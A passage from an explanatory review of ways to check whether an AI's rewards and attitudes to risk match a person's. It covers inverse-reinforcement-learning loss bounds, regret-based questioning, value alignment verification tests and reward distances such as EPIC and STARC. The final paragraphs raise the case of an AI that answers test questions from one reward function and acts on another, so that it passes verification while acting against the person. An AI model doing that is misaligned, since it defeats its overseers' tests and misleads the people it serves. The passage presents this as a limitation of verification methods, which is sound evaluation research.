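4. Report the one that exceeds, say, 95% of the others, moved up slightly to allow for the limited number of draws.

With 1,000 draws, they would report the 961st shortfall rather than the 950th. This adjustment treats the draws as independent, but their sampler moves through the reward functions in steps, so neighbouring draws resemble each other and the true uncertainty is larger than the adjustment allows for.

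They tested the method on 200 random grid worlds with simulated demonstrators who never made mistakes. The 95% limit averaged about 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. The true shortfall was below the limit in about 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical guarantee gave a limit of 142.6 for one demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. In these grids the rewards of any two squares differ by at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10, and a limit of 142.6, though correct, gives no useful information.

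In a second test, Brown and Niekum took one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes and used the method to rank three policies from it.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case limit on the loss | 95% limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

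The 95% limit ranks the policies correctly. The worst-case limit ranks the safe policy last because it allows for a person who cares only about which lane the car is in, and the demonstrator used the lanes more evenly than the safe policy does. The demonstrator consistently avoided collisions, so such a person is very unlikely, but a worst-case limit doesn't take likelihood into account.

The method fails if the softmax model overestimates how reliably the demonstrator makes good choices. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time and the model assumed near-perfect choices, the limits were often below the true loss.

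"Risk" in this method refers to the observer's uncertainty about the rewards. The method still treats the person as risk-neutral. To judge an AI for someone with a curved utility, the observer would draw utilities instead of rewards and add the accumulated reward to the state when computing each best policy.

### Choosing a policy and the next question

An observer who distrusts priors can use the minimax regret criterion, which selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. The largest regrets in the long-shot problem are as follows.

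| Policy | If the long shot is better for the person | If the wide action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wide | 0.1 | 0 |
| Long shot 20% of the time, otherwise wide | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Randomising gives the smallest guarantee, 0.08. It hedges against the observer's ignorance of the person's utility, but the person knows that utility and would prefer one action or the other.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, compute such policies for unknown rewards. They find the best policy against a short list of possible rewards, add the reward under which that policy loses most, and repeat. We can do the same with utilities. If the list starts with a utility that favours the long shot, the first policy is the long shot, which loses 0.4 under its worst-case utility. After we add that utility to the list, the best policy is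 the 20% mixture. No utility in the feasible set makes the mixture lose more than 0.08, so the search stops.

They then use the result to decide what to ask. Each question is whether the reward for an action in a state is above the midpoint of its possible range, which an interviewer can present as a standard gamble. A simple rule is to always ask about the reward with the widest range. Their preferred rule also accounts for how often the current policy, or the policy that beats it in the worst case, would collect that reward, because a very uncertain reward doesn't matter if neither policy earns it.

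Simulated users answered questions about 20 random problems with 50 rewards each. The preferred rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. At the end, the ranges of the rewards still had 68% of their original total length. Asking about the widest range reduced the total to 16% but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

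These results support asking only about what affects the decision. But the simulated users always answered correctly, and one wrong answer would permanently exclude the true reward. Regan and Boutilier also leave open what happens when people confuse the immediate reward of a state with the later rewards it leads to.

### Testing an AI with a few questions

The methods so far need the AI's complete policy. An alternative is to question the AI. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test, a short list of questions that works for any AI. The paper calls a policy ε-value aligned if, from every state, it falls at most ε short of the best policy under the person's reward function. This is stricter than limiting the shortfall from the usual starting state, because it also covers states the AI would not normally reach.

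Their exact tests assume that the AI is rational, meaning that it maximises some reward function of its own, and that this function is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. The person's best policy then implies a list of inequalities that the AI's weights must satisfy. The tester removes redundant inequalities and turns the rest into questions. The inequalities have to be strict because an AI with zero reward for everything is indifferent between all policies, so it might follow the worst one.

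The approach also works for utilities when the rewards are known. In the job-and-venture problem, an AI that maximises expected utility is certain to follow the best policy for a person with square-root utility if the AI strictly prefers the first option in each row.

| Required preference | Alternative | Risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| sure 50 | even chance of 150 or 0 | fails |
| even chance of 450 or 300 | sure 350 | passes |
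| 50 with chance ½, 300 or 450 with chance ¼ each | sure 150 | passes |
| 50 with chance ½, 300 or 450 with chance ¼ each | even chance of 250 or 100 | passes |

The questions never mention the AI's own utility function, and the tester doesn't need to infer it.

Checking a utility also takes fewer questions than inferring one. Suppose the person values 250 euros at exactly half the utility of 1,000. The tester can offer the AI a choice between a sure 250 and a 49% chance of 1,000, then repeat the offer with a 51% chance. If the AI takes the sure amount the first time and the gamble the second, it values 250 euros at between 49% and 51% of the utility of 1,000. Without a target value, a tester who halved the range with each question would need six questions to be as precise. Brown and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards. If the tester can build any environment and see the AI's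 entire optimal policy in it, two environments are enough to verify ε-alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards. Each of these two queries can reveal thousands of actions, so the test is short only if we count queries rather than actions.

A tester who can see only individual actions cannot verify an AI exactly, because an AI that acts correctly in a state once may act differently there next time. Brown and colleagues therefore compare rules for choosing which states to test. Testing every state where the choice matters a lot leads to many redundant questions. Testing along a few especially informative paths took fewer questions and was almost perfectly accurate in simulated grids.

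They also considered people who can't write down their reward function. In a driving simulation, they collected comparisons between pairs of trajectories and built a test from the answers. With a simulated person, one test of six questions classified every candidate reward function correctly. In a small pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%, which would be far too low for approving a car. The pilot was too preliminary to show whether the errors came from inconsistent answers, missing features or something else.

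### Distances between reward functions

If the AI's reward function is available, it can be compared directly with the one inferred from the person. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping can make two rewards look very different without changing the best policy. A useful distance should be zero for such pairs. A distance that can be zero between different objects is called a pseudometric.

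*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance between reward functions called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC converts each reward function into a standard form that removes shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites. The paper proves that this distance limits how much an optimal policy for one reward can lose under the other. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in new environments.

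EPIC can apply to new environments because its standard form does not depend on the transition probabilities. In the earlier example, a person in state A could go to B or stay, and the reward for going was 1, or −8 in the shaped version. If the −8 consists of 1 for going and −9 for arriving in B, then in a new environment where going leads back to A, it would earn 1 under both reward functions and still be the better choice. But an observer who has never seen anyone go from A back to A has no data on the reward for that transition. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC because its standard form averages over transitions that may never occur, where a learned reward can be badly wrong.

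*STARC* (2023) makes a more basic objection by proving that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss compared with what is at stake. Two rewards can agree closely on impossible transitions, which dominate the correlation, and disagree on the few that matter. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances can use the actual transition probabilities. One version adjusts each reward using the value of a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. It subtracts the policy's value in the current state and adds its discounted value in the next state. The table applies this version to the example, with a discount factor of 0.9.

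| Reward function | Going | Staying | Each stage in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped | −8 | 0 | 1 |
| Original or shaped, standardised | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Pays 1 for staying, standardised | −0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

The final step rescales each standardised reward to the same length. The original and shaped rewards are then identical, and the reward for staying is their exact opposite, which puts it as far from them as possible. *STARC* proves that a distance built this way bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so the loss must be small when the distance is small and can be large when the distance is large.

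That guarantee holds only for the transition probabilities used in the calculation. If going leads back to A and still has a shaped reward of −8, the same procedure puts the original and shaped rewards at the maximum distance. An observer therefore has to choose between a distance that requires reliable rewards for transitions nobody has seen and one that they must recompute whenever the dynamics change. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to data that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

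Both kinds of distance assume a risk-neutral agent. For a person with a curved utility, shaping can change which option is best, as when it turned the 150-euro gamble into a sure 75 euros. The AI and the person may therefore choose differently even if the distance between their rewards is zero.

### Comparing an AI's attitude to risk with a person's

The most direct comparison would put the same risky choices to an AI and to the person it acts for. Neither Lazzati and Metelli nor Brown and colleagues did this. Lazzati and Metelli questioned only people. Brown and colleagues tested whether an AI's rewards matched a person's, but in a setting where both were risk-neutral.

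The share of matching answers would be a poor summary of such a study. In the four-question test above, the risk-neutral AI gives three of the required answers, yet its policy costs the person 12 euros. An AI with exponential utility and c = 0.01 gives only the first required answer. It takes the job and then the sure 50, so the person ends with 150 euros, about 23 less than the best policy is worth to them. The AI with more wrong answers costs the person more here, but a test with many questions about small sums and few about large ones could easily reverse the order. A study should therefore report the loss in the person's own expected utility, preferably as a certainty equivalent in euros.

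The evaluation should also repeat questions on different days, because inconsistency in a person's answers limits how closely any AI can match them. If the AI is a language model that answers questions in text but acts by other means, the researchers would also need to test its actions, because its answers may not predict what it does.

### What a passed test covers

Suppose a developer builds an AI that maximises U₁ from the long-shot example, for a person whose true utility is U₂. In the original problem the AI takes the wide action, as the person does, so its shortfall is zero. When the narrow action becomes a long shot, the AI switches to it and the person loses about 20% of the expected utility they could have had. Testing the AI on the original problem misses this loss because that problem does not involve the comparison on which the two utilities differ. A tester who expects the odds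 to change should compute the range of possible losses under the new odds before relying on the original result.

A result for one person may not apply to another, even if both have behaved identically so far. Someone with utility U₁ would also have taken the wide action, and the same AI would serve them perfectly after the change. An AI that acts for many people would need to ask each of them the deciding question, or at least those its policy could serve badly.

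The result also depends on the observer's assumption about how the person chooses. An observer who mistook short-sightedness for risk aversion in the job-and-venture problem would approve an AI that takes a sure 30 euros over an even chance of 150. That would cost the short-sighted person the equivalent of 7.50 euros each time, even though the observer would have calculated everything correctly.

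Testing an AI by asking it questions also assumes that its answers come from the same reward function that guides its actions, and the proofs of Brown and colleagues depend on this assumption. An AI that used one function to answer and another to act could answer every question correctly and still act against the person's preferences. Watching the AI's actions avoids this problem, but only in the situations the tester observes.
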